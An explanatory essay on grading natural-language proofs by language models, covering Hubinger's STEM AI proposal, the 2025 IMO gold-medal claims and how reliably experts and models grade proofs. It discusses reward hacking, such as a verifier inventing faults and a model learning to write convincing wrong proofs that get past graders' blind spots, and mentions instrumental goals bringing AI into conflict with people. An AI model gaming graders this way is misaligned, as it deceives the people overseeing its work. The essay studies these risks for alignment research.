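# Natural-language proofs graded by people and models: does training on the grades reward persuasion?

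## What is STEM AI, and why does it matter who checks a proof?

STEM AI is a proposal for building a powerful AI system that knows a great deal about science, engineering and mathematics but very little about people. Hubinger (2020) describes it in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The idea is that a system that knows little about how people think would be worse at fooling them. Mathematics seems like the natural subject for it because the truth of a theorem does not depend on anyone's opinion.

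A system that learns mathematics still needs someone or something to grade its work. When a problem has a numerical answer, a program can compare the system's answer with the known one. Proofs are harder to grade. Language models, the systems that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proofs in ordinary prose, and by 2025 some wrote them well enough for a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Either people or other language models grade these proofs, and the developers of those models want them to grade as people would. This raises a doubt about STEM AI, because a system could study only mathematics and still learn from its grades what people approve of.

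### Informal and formal proof

Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, which are arguments in ordinary language with some symbols. These proofs leave out whatever the writer expects a reader to fill in, and checking one means reading it. Here is a short example in the style of a school olympiad.

> *Claim.* For all real numbers a, b and c, a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca².
>
> *Proof.* Without loss of generality, let a ≥ b ≥ c. The left side minus the right side equals (a − b)(b − c)(a − c). Each bracket is zero or positive, so the product is too.

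The factorisation and the last sentence are correct, but the claim is false. With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4.

The error is in the first four words. Mathematicians write "without loss of generality", or WLOG, when one case covers all the others, usually because of a symmetry. Harrison, in *Without Loss of Generality*, illustrates a sound use with Schur's inequality, which states that, for non-negative a, b and c and any whole number k ≥ 0, the sum aᵏ(a − b)(a − c) + bᵏ(b − a)(b − c) + cᵏ(c − a)(c − b) is never negative. Swapping any two letters leaves the sum unchanged, so a proof for one of the six possible orderings of a, b and c covers them all. Chen (2014), in *A Brief Introduction to Olympiad Inequalities*, opens a proof of another symmetric inequality with the same assumption, so anyone who has trained for competitions has often seen the phrase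 used correctly.

The false claim has only part of that symmetry. Rotating the letters (a to b, b to c, c to a) changes neither side, so the writer can assume that a is the largest. But swapping two letters exchanges the two sides, so the proof covers only half the cases because it also assumes an order for b and c. In the other half, the inequality is reversed unless two of the numbers are equal.

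A formal proof does not allow this. Its author writes it in a computer language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step against the rules of logic. Lean's command for the step in question is called wlog. According to its documentation page, *Without loss of generality tactic*, the command splits the task into two goals. The first is to prove the original claim with the extra assumption added, which is the part the informal proof above deals with. The second is to prove the claim when the assumption fails, and here the author may use the fact that the claim holds whenever the assumption is true. With the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the ordered case gives the inequality for a = 2, b = 1, c = 0, which amounts to 4 ≥ 2. The second goal requires 2 ≥ 4, which is false, so Lean will not accept the proof.

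Harrison worked in a similar system, HOL Light, and proved a general theorem that justifies the step for three numbers. To use it, an author must show that the property still holds after swapping the first two numbers and after swapping the last two. For Schur's inequality, one line of automation proves this. In geometry the same task can be much harder, and Harrison quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales, who needed nearly a hundred auxiliary results to justify his appeals to symmetry. When Abramov (2025), in *Canonical example for wlog tactic*, asked the Lean community's forum how the command works, Riccardo Brasca explained the two goals and added that working with it is often a pain. This work partly explains why most mathematics stays informal. Formal checking also has loopholes, such as a theorem whose formal statement differs from the one its author had in mind.

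Readers differ in how they treat a gap in a proof. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give an example of a marking scheme, a list of what earns and loses points, for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The scheme gives zero credit for an "unjustified WLOG" (without loss of generality). Yet the reference solution to the same problem opens with a WLOG that it explains in half a sentence, and a solution that fails to justify that reduction can still score 6 out of 7. The grader has to judge whether the missing justification is trivial or a real gap in the proof.

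Instructions to graders rely on the same sort of judgment. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large study of proofs by language models, human judges were told to pass any solution that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. They could forgive a missed case that is easy to prove, or a skipped step that follows without much reasoning, but had to fail a solution that calls a step trivial when it is not immediately obvious. "Easy", "much" and "immediately" all describe a reader's effort. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, sort suspected errors into substantial, minor and not real. They note that the line between minor and substantial depends on the task, since a proof sketch can tolerate slips that would be dangerous elsewhere. Informal grading is not arbitrary, because a competent reader who tries 0, 1 and 2 will reject the proof above,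 but it does depend on the reader thinking to try them.

### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and some procedure gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the others less likely, and the cycle repeats. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a small proof-writing model this way. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and a second language model scored every attempt from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme. Each batch contained 64 problems, or 1,024 graded proofs. The researchers left out problems on which every attempt failed, since 16 equal scores give no basis for favoring one attempt over another.

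The training algorithm works only from the reward, not from what its designers meant, so if there is a way to raise the reward without doing the task better, training can find it. Researchers call this reward hacking. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this could happen when training a verifier, a model that finds faults in proofs and scores them. The verifier was rewarded for matching scores given by mathematical experts, so on a flawed proof it could earn the full reward by giving the right low score and making up the faults. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had another model check whether the listed faults were real.

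Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law (named after the British economist Charles Goodhart), the tendency of a good measure to stop tracking its target once people or algorithms optimize for the measure itself. For example, if a call centre is paid by the number of calls it closes, its calls get shorter, whether or not callers' problems are solved.

Developers used to reward models for reaching the right final answer to a competition math problem, and the models became very good at final answers. But a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or errors that happen to cancel. Shao and colleagues report that models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and often declared wrong proofs valid, even when the flaws were obvious. The final answer had been a fair measure of reasoning, but training on it improved the answers more than the reasoning. The obvious fix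 is to grade the whole proof. That replaces the final answer with a reader's verdict, which is also only a measure of reasoning, so training on it could improve the verdicts more than the proofs.

### What Hubinger proposed, and what he doubted

Hubinger's overview assesses each of its eleven proposals on two questions of safety and two of practicality. The first safety question, *outer alignment*, is whether people would like a system that actually pursued the objective its designers train it for. The second, *inner alignment*, is whether training would produce a system that pursues that objective rather than a different one.

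STEM AI means training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. Developers also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the inside of a neural network, to make sure that the model's reasoning stays within its sandbox, the closed world of those problems. The choice of problems limits what training rewards the model for learning, and the inspection is meant to catch anything else it learns.

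In return, Hubinger hopes for a system that is very capable at technical work but lacks complex models of human behaviour, which would make it much less able to trick people. He cites an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant for the fuller argument about the dangers of human models, meaning anything in an AI system that represents how people think, judge or approve. He also suggests, more speculatively, that a system that models agents such as humans may be more inclined to become an agent with its own aims, and that leaving humans out could make this easier to prevent.

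He thinks STEM AI is probably not outer aligned. In the limit, the systems that do best at the training problems would likely have convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any purpose, such as acquiring resources. Pursuing those goals would bring them into conflict with people. The hope is that a model confined to its sandbox never reaches that point.

But the sandbox condition is not enough by itself, because a model that considers only technical problems could create other models to help solve them, and those might consider anything. Hubinger suggests either preventing the trained model from running any optimisation process of its own, or ensuring that any such process is *myopic*, meaning that it picks its outputs by a fixed standard, regardless of their consequences. He does not claim to know how to enforce either, only that the absence of human models might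 make it easier.

His last reservation is that STEM AI could not help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. That work involves thinking about people, and STEM AI's safety comes from not thinking about them. Every other proposal on his list can be used for alignment. STEM AI could bring enormous benefits, and he mentions protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses, but it might also speed up the arrival of other powerful systems without making them any safer.

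These doubts assume that the system has been kept ignorant of people. Whether it has been depends on how its answers are graded, which the proposal leaves open. A formal checker is a fixed program that accepts or rejects a proof based only on the proof and the rules of logic. If a reader grades the proofs instead, acceptance also depends on the reader, including how patient they are and whether they question a phrase like "without loss of generality". A wrong proof that gets past the reader earns the same reward as a right one. The difference between what is correct and what the reader accepts is, in effect, information about the reader, and training on the reward passes some of it to the model.

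A language model acting as grader is also a fixed program, at least while nobody retrains it, but its developers have deliberately fitted it to human judgment. It therefore imitates human readers, with some errors of its own added. Shao and colleagues scored proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1 and rewarded their verifier with 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so a verifier that gave 0.5 where the expert gave 0 received half the reward. Ma and colleagues trained nothing, but they searched through combinations of model, instructions and reference material for the one whose scores came closest to those of human experts. The best was off by 0.93 points on average, on the 0–7 scale.

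How much this matters is unclear. Writing a correct proof is a very good way to get it accepted, so nearly all of what a model learns from its readers may be mathematics. The proof-writing models of 2025 and 2026 also don't test STEM AI in its pure form. QED-Nano and DeepSeekMath-V2 both began as language models already trained on large amounts of human writing, including plenty of material about people. For these models, the question is what training on grades adds.

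### Three uses of a grader

Developers use graders in three ways, and the worry about persuasion applies much more to some than to others. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a good example because Shao and colleagues used graders in all three ways.

Mathematical experts marked the finished model's best proofs and credited it with five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. If those experts overlooked a mistake, the published result is too high, but the model itself is unchanged.

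They also used grades to choose among attempts. For each hard problem, the system produced 64 proofs, read each one 64 times for faults, kept the highest-scoring proofs and rewrote them in light of the faults found. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 readings. Nie and colleagues study a simpler version, in which a grader throws out bad candidates so that experts have less to read. If one candidate in twenty is valid, experts without a filter read twenty proofs for every valid one. With a filter that rejects 80% of the wrong proofs and 5% of the right ones, their formula for the experts' workload gives five. Four of those five are wrong proofs that the grader accepted.

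Selection therefore favours mistakes that suit the grader, but only if they appear in the pool. If a model writes a certain kind of convincing wrong proof once in 10,000 attempts, a pool of 16 attempts will contain one about 0.16% of the time, however highly the grader would score it. Repeated rewriting is more likely to produce one. Neither method changes the model, so it starts the next problem with the same odds.

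The third use is training, where the grades change which proofs the model tends to write. For example, a model might make 16 attempts at a problem that is too hard for it. Fifteen stall and earn a point or two. The sixteenth gets past the difficult part with an unjustified appeal to symmetry, and the grader gives it 7. The algorithm then makes proofs like the sixteenth more likely on this problem and, to some degree, on others. If the grader keeps missing the fault, the next round makes such proofs more likely still. This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone.

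These uses are easy to confuse. Shao and colleagues compared DeepSeekMath-V2 with models from OpenAI and Google on 91 problems of their own, using their final verifier to measure correctness. DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained against verifiers from the same series and the other models had not, so its lead there is weaker evidence than the experts' marks.

A similar caution applies to Ma and colleagues' test of their grader. They had it pick the best of 16 proofs for each problem. Its picks averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 4.62 for picks based on human scores and 2.48 for picks by a crude right-or-wrong grader. They treat this kind of test as a standard proxy for how well a grader would work as a reward. But the 16 proofs came from a model that had never trained against that grader, so the model had no chance to learn which mistakes the grader misses.

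## How were the 2025 olympiad proofs by language models graded?

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its language models had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), exactly enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote informal proofs, so someone had to read and grade them. The two companies arranged the grading differently, and it is not clear that either followed the procedure the contest uses for students.

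### How the IMO marks students

Each country sends up to six school students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025), the medal boundaries were 35 for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. One British student scored 7, 7, 3, 6, 0 and 0, for a total of 23 and a bronze medal.

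Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations*, the host country appoints a group of coordinators for each problem. Before the contest, the chief coordinator oversees the writing of the marking schemes, and a jury of the national team leaders approves them. Afterwards, the leaders and the coordinators read the students' scripts separately, then meet to agree on a score. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the problem captain (the head coordinator for that problem), then to the chief coordinator and finally to the jury. For students from the host country, the leaders of the country that proposed the problem take over the coordinators' job, so that the hosts don't mark their own team.

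Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, was a coordinator in 2024 and 2025. Writing as vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, he explains that before seeing any scripts, coordinators solve the problem themselves, then try to predict what partial progress students will make and decide how many points it should earn. In 2025 his group spent a long time arguing about a deduction that, as far as he knows, no student made, and was less prepared for some of the mistakes that students did make.

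One of those mistakes shows what a marking scheme has to settle. Problem 3 asked about functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. The answer is 4, and a full proof needs an example of a function that reaches it. In some scripts the example was correct except that it set f(2) = 8. This is impossible, because putting a = b = 2 into the condition shows that f(2) must divide 4. A student who makes this mistake has understood nearly everything, but the example fails. The graders must decide how many points to deduct and deduct the same number from every student who makes the mistake. vEnhance calls the 2025 scheme for this problem harsh, and several times he had to fetch the problem captain to assure a leader that it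 was that strict.

The leaders make the best honest case for their students, while the coordinators try to keep the marks uniform across countries. Every script therefore has one reader who wants to find merit in it and another who has no stake in that student. The process isn't blind, since the coordinators know which country's leader they are meeting.

### OpenAI's graders and Google DeepMind's

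OpenAI gave an experimental model the official 2025 IMO problem statements under the students' time limits, without internet access or other tools. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the announcement by Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher. Wei wrote that three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently and agreed unanimously on the final scores. They gave full marks on Problems 1 to 5. The model produced no solution to Problem 6.

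Wei did not name the medalists, describe a marking scheme, or say what happened if their first marks differed. Three marks of 7 are better evidence if the graders reached them separately than if they discussed the proof until they agreed. Even separate marks would not expose an error that all three graders tend to miss. Because the model scored nothing on Problem 6, losing one point on any other problem would have reduced its gold medal to a silver.

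In 2024, Google DeepMind attempted the olympiad problems with two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which scored 28 points. They worked in formal languages such as Lean, and experts translated the problems for them by hand. In 2025 the company used a version of its Gemini model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so people had to check the proofs. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators graded and certified the proofs by the criteria they used for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, publicly confirmed Gemini's score.

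Dolinar's confirmation covers only the answers. Luong and Lockhart say in a closing note that the IMO's review did not cover the system, the process or the underlying model. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Dolinar says that the IMO cannot validate how much computing a company used, whether people were involved, or whether the results can be reproduced.

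Some of the graders objected to claims that models' solutions were officially graded. In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader calls such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from using a channel that everyone in charge of the contest has endorsed. In the forum post *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a coordinator describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking for marks on the spot. A coordinator at a party doesn't have the confidential marking scheme, a team leader to argue with, or colleagues to keep the marks consistent.

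Neither writer says which company was carrying the laptops. Dolinar's statement strongly suggests that Google DeepMind did more than collect a few friendly opinions, since the IMO endorsed that score. It is less clear whether the IMO's coordinators followed the whole procedure, and nobody has said who filled the team leader's role for the model, which had no country to represent.

In the same post, the coordinator also points out that there were no formal rules for AI entries and that companies could withhold poor results, while students' scores are published even when they are zero. The two scores of 35 are therefore the ones that companies chose to announce, out of an unknown number of attempts by the industry, a problem that better marking would not have solved.

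In a discussion on the Lean community's forum on 28 June, a little over two weeks before the contest, Myers and Buzzard (2025) considered what a fair test would require. Joseph Myers pointed out that the IMO does not publish its marking schemes, so developers who wanted an independent assessment should be asking the organisers for coordinators, who could mark the models' scripts after marking the students' work on the same problems.

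OpenAI says it never had that option. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quotes Noam Brown, another of its researchers. Brown says the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to invite it to a formal version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language, and he says nobody approached it about a natural-language version. OpenAI therefore needed people to grade its natural-language proofs, and it chose them itself.

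### The public models

The models publicly available at the time did much worse when experts graded their proofs. In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov and colleagues (2025) tested several leading models on the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest with the same format as the IMO, within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experts independently marked each attempt out of 7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points. Every other model earned less than 5%, although models of this generation were already doing very well in contests that require only a numerical answer.

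The same group runs MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems before they can leak into training data, and it repeated the exercise on the IMO in July. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that each model had four entries per problem. For each entry, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the human graders. People therefore read four of the 128 proofs a model wrote for each problem. MathArena's team thought this selection raised the scores considerably.

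Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models that were public before the contest. It solved Problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. The best public models that MathArena has graded on these six problems scored slightly under 40%, or fewer than 17 points, and a bronze medal required 19. These scores are old, and they matter here mainly because MathArena's graders had to judge many wrong proofs, while the readers of the two companies' proofs may not have seen any.

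MathArena wrote its own marking schemes, and Myers did not know how closely they resembled the official ones. MathArena's scores are therefore not quite comparable with those from IMO coordinators, which matters when a single point can decide a medal.

| | Graders | Marking scheme | Did graders know whose proof it was? | Who chose the graders | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Team leaders and IMO coordinators | The IMO's | Yes | Each country and the host | Every score |
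| OpenAI | Three former medalists | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | OpenAI | Proofs and score |
| Google DeepMind | IMO coordinators | The IMO's, according to the company | Undisclosed | The IMO | Proofs and score |
| MathArena | Two experts per proof | Its own | No | MathArena | Proofs and scores |

In their announcements, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind mentioned whether it had paid anyone for the grading.

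### Clear, precise and easy to follow

Dolinar confirmed Google DeepMind's score and said that the IMO's graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". A proof has to be precise to be correct, but "clear" and "easy to follow" describe what it was like to read the proofs. A correct proof can be hard to read, and the wrong proof about a²b + b²c + c²a in the previous section was very easy to follow.

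Clarity isn't supposed to earn marks by itself. Schemes like the ones vEnhance worked on give marks for mathematical steps, such as a key idea for one of the cases, and a complete proof gets 7 however it reads. Clarity could still affect marks indirectly. It makes errors easier to find, but it may also make a tired grader less suspicious of a wrong proof.

OpenAI's proofs make a useful comparison because they were so badly written. Commenters under the coordinator's post describe Google DeepMind's solutions as polished English with neatly set formulas, and OpenAI's as weird, if still recognisably mathematical. Epoch AI reproduces part of OpenAI's solution to Problem 3. The model has already shown that f(n) always divides nⁿ and that, unless f(n) = n for every n, f(r) = 1 for every odd prime r. The next step is to show that in this second case no odd prime r divides any value f(n). If r did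 divide f(n), then taking a = n and b = r in the definition would show that f(n) divides rⁿ − 1, since f(r) = 1, and so r would divide rⁿ − 1 too. But r divides rⁿ, and it can't divide two numbers that differ by 1. The model writes this last step as "r^n divisible by r, difference -1 mod r, impossible". The wording is poor, but the argument is correct, and a reader who knows the notation can check it in a minute.

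Both sets of proofs got 35, so OpenAI lost no marks for ugly writing, at least from the graders it had chosen. The grading didn't test whether good writing wins marks for bad mathematics. The ten solutions that earned these scores all appear to be right, and on Problem 6 neither company's model found the correct answer, so no grader had to decide whether a plausible argument for it held up. A grader who accepted everything that looked like a finished solution would have given the same scores as a very careful one. Testing whether good writing hides bad mathematics would require wrong proofs in both styles and graders who didn't know which proofs were wrong.

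### What outsiders could check

Both companies published their proofs, so anyone can check the mathematics. One commenter under the coordinator's post read the answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected each to score 7, but complained that OpenAI's solution to Problem 4 was roundabout. A second commenter found the solutions they had read complete. Neither had read the full set, but Epoch AI compared the solutions to all five problems with the way people solve them and found no logical gaps. These readers had no reason to be lenient, so their judgments support OpenAI's score of 35 better than those of the graders it chose.

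How the models produced the proofs is much harder to check. As far as the commenters knew, neither company had published its prompts. One commenter said they would call it cheating if the number 6 appeared anywhere in the prompt for Problem 4, because the solution depends on multiples of 6. Google DeepMind did disclose that it gave its model general hints on how to approach IMO problems and access to a collection of good solutions to other problems. Its model also explored several approaches in parallel before giving an answer. Scientific American compares the common practice of generating many solutions and submitting the best one to letting several students work separately and then hand in their strongest script. Such selection doesn't make the proofs less correct, but it means we can't tell from full marks on five submissions how often the model's unselected attempts are right.

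Epoch AI thought the result was little evidence about progress in mathematical ability, mostly because of bad luck with the problems. On Evan Chen's difficulty scale, the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was a "brutal" 50. Google had already announced in May that a version of Gemini could solve a problem rated 30. No problem was rated between 30 and 50, where a solution could have shown whether the new models were better. vEnhance makes a similar point about the medals, noting that 45 contestants tied on exactly 35 points.

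The models' work on Problem 1 looked different from a person's. The problem asks how a set of lines can cover a triangular array of points. A person notices that in all but the smallest triangles one of the lines must run along a side, removes it, and is left with the same problem one size smaller. Evan Chen's reference solution makes this reduction in a sentence. Both models needed paragraphs of algebra, and Epoch AI suspects that they could not picture the smaller triangle. A grader therefore has more to read and more places to miss a mistake, in an argument that the people who wrote the marking scheme may not have expected. A commenter under the coordinator's post preferred Google's approach, which was less intuitive but ended up neater.

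The models' reliability impressed Epoch AI. Each model had one submission per problem and got five out of five. These natural-language proofs couldn't be checked automatically, but people have well-developed standards for judging whether a proof is valid, so the models had apparently learned to meet a standard that only readers could apply. On these problems, the proofs that met that standard were also correct.

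### What the companies disclosed about training

The marks described so far came after training ended, so they did not change the models. Both companies said very little about how the models learned to write proofs that readers accept.

OpenAI did not say where the rewards in its model's training came from. Wei wrote that progress on long proofs required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". Brown, in remarks quoted by Willison, credited new general-purpose techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. He contrasted IMO proofs, which can take experts hours to grade, with the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The rewards could have come from a verifier like the one DeepSeek later described, from people, or from something else. The medalists' marks are harder to interpret without knowing which. If OpenAI trained the model on the judgments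 of people like the medalists, or of a verifier fitted to such people's judgments, the medalists would probably have shared some of the blind spots that the model had been free to exploit in training.

Google DeepMind disclosed a little more. Luong and Lockhart mention new reinforcement learning techniques that use multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, and they thank about 50 experts for "providing data and evaluations". So people with mathematical training judged or supplied material during the system's development. The company has not disclosed whether it ever used their judgments as a reward or only to track its progress.

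Commenters under the coordinator's post report several theories about the strange prose in OpenAI's proofs: that the company had overtrained the model on human feedback, that the proofs were the model's private working notes, or that it had learned to be brief to save space. If human readers had heavily rewarded the model for pleasing them, its proofs would probably have been more pleasant to read, so the style is weak evidence against that theory. It isn't evidence against training with an automatic grader that doesn't penalize terse notes.

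### The 2026 contest

Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), scored 42 out of 42 at the following year's IMO in Shanghai. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system, Celia. Only seven of the 666 students also got full marks.

The grading appears to have become more orderly. GMA Network reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and then had a fixed time to submit solutions. According to Xiaohongshu, the rules prohibited human intervention during the test, and the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) quotes the company as calling this the official IMO grading process. If that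 is right, entrants no longer had to choose between hiring their own medalists and hoping a coordinator had time. This arrangement would also be close to what Myers had recommended.

However, that description comes largely from a company with a perfect score to advertise. The International Mathematical Olympiad updated its annual rules in December 2025 for the Shanghai contest, and they contain no provision for AI entries. They don't specify who marks a model's proofs or whether the markers know that a model wrote them. They also don't require companies to publish bad results, so a company that scored 20 in Shanghai could have kept its score private.

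Other scores from 2026 were unofficial. InternetUA also reports that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and announced 42 points for each. The report does not mention who marked the solutions.

Language models have moved beyond olympiad problems and now prove research-level theorems, whose proofs are harder to grade. IMO coordinators know that each problem has a solution short enough for a student to find in an afternoon, they have solved it themselves before they read a script, and they see a hundred or so other attempts at it. The reader of a new research proof usually has none of these advantages.

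## How reliably do people and models grade proofs?

Two experts grading the same olympiad proof agree about nine times in ten on whether it is right, and the best models agree with experts about as often. But a grader can agree with experts on most proofs and still accept many of the wrong ones, and training on its grades then rewards the model for those wrong proofs.

### What a benchmark for graders contains

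The gold-medal proofs of 2025 were a poor test of the people who graded them, because hardly any of the proofs were wrong. To measure a grader, researchers need a mixture of right and wrong proofs whose grades they already know. Each entry in such a benchmark has a problem, a candidate proof (usually by a language model) and an expert's grade. Many entries also have a marking scheme and a reference solution, which is a correct proof to compare with the candidate. The researchers then compare the grader's grade with the expert's, which the grader hasn't seen.

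For *The Open Proof Corpus*, thirteen people who had competed at the IMO, or come close to selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. They marked each proof as right or wrong, explained why, and could decline to grade one that was too convoluted. After the first few hundred proofs, they also saw a list of possible faults from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, but not a verdict. The human graders and o4-mini agreed about as often after this change as before it, which suggests that the list did not bias the human grades towards the model's.

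To get finer grades, Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, a benchmark of 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 contest problems, each proof scored from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable. Five experts then scored the proofs, using each scheme as a guide so that an unexpected but valid approach could still earn full marks.

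In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, each meant to lower the grade by a chosen number of points. The hand-made part of their benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has only 48 proofs, but the researchers know where the errors are, whereas an error in a model-written proof is unknown until a reader finds it. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make.

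### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of proofs to which two graders give the same grade. It works well enough for right-or-wrong grades. On a scale from 0 to 7 it works badly, because it treats 6 against 7 as no better than 0 against 7. Suppose an expert and two other graders score four proofs:

| Proof | Expert | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
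| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Grader A never gives a proof the same score as the expert, so its agreement is 0%. Most people would still prefer it to Grader B, which has 75% agreement but gave full marks to a worthless proof.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) fits that preference better:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores for the same proof) ÷ (average squared gap over all pairings of one grader's scores with the other's)

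Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. The division corrects for how far apart the scores would be if the graders' marks were unrelated. For A, the gap is always 1, so the average squared gap is 1. For B, it is 49 ÷ 4 = 12.25. The average squared gap over all 16 pairings is 18.5 for both, so A has a QWK of 0.95 and B has 0.34. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a grader who gives every proof the same score gets 0.

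*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) points out that QWK can be low even when two graders agree on almost everything. This can happen when nearly all the proofs deserve the same score, because the graders would then seldom differ even by chance. Attempts at hard problems are often like this, since most of them score 0. Simpler measures can instead make a poor grader look good. On a set of proofs from MathArena, always guessing the most common grade would land within one point of the human grade 56% of the time, even though Mahdavi and colleagues had already removed most of the zeros.

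QWK also treats generous and harsh grading alike. If B had given 0 to the last proof instead of 7 to the first, its QWK would still be 0.34. Generous grading is worse for training because it rewards a wrong proof, while harsh grading only fails to reward a good one.

The most important figure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong proofs that a grader accepts. Graders with the same overall accuracy can have different false-positive rates. Suppose 30 of 100 proofs are right. A generous grader accepts all 30 right proofs and 10 wrong ones, while a strict grader accepts 20 right proofs and no wrong ones. Both are 90% accurate, but the generous grader has a false-positive rate of 14% and the strict one has 0%. A grader who rejected every proof without reading it would still be 70% accurate.

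### How often experts agree

Two experts separately graded about a tenth of the proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each expert errs independently on a fraction p of the proofs, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, and p is about 5%.

Assuming that the experts' mistakes are independent is generous, because both can overlook the same error. They also err mostly by accepting wrong proofs. A coordinator reviewed their disagreements and found that most arose because one expert had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have helped. About 57% of the proofs in the corpus are wrong. If every disagreement arose from an oversight, each expert would be accepting around 9% of the wrong proofs, plus any whose errors they both missed.

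Agreement on scores is lower. The two experts in Ospanov and colleagues' study gave the same score to 58% of the Trojan-Bench proofs. Their scores were within one point on 85% and within two on 94%. Their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.76. In ProofBench, more than one expert graded 41% of the proofs. Their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and they settled their differences by discussion.

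Research-level proofs seem to be even harder to grade. *IMProofBench* (2025) reports 144 comparisons between people who graded answers to the same 43 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. The extra graders knew less about each question than the specialist who would normally grade it, so these figures probably understate how reliable the specialists are. They may be a fair guide to how reliably a competent mathematician from a neighbouring field would grade the proof.

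### Models deciding between right and wrong

*The Open Proof Corpus* tested models as graders on 292 held-out proofs. Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so a grader could reach 64% accuracy by rejecting everything. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.3% with a single reading of each proof. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 61.4%, which is worse than rejecting everything. Training a small model on the experts' verdicts raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%.

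GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.8% when it graded each proof five times and the majority decided. The team calls this human-level, since two experts agree 90.4% of the time. The comparison is fair in that both figures measure agreement with a fallible expert. By the same arithmetic as before, GPT-5's own error rate is about 6% for one reading and 5% for the majority of five. But the accuracy doesn't determine the false-positive rate. GPT-5 would be accepting 14% of the wrong proofs if every remaining disagreement were a wrong proof it accepted, and none of them if every disagreement were a right proof it rejected.

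If GPT-5's errors had been independent across its five readings, the majority vote would almost never have been wrong. Voting would then have raised its agreement with the experts to about 95%, with the experts' own errors accounting for the rest. The actual gain was less than a third of that, so GPT-5 must mostly make the same mistakes each time. Grading again does not remove these blind spots, which are errors that a grader misses systematically.

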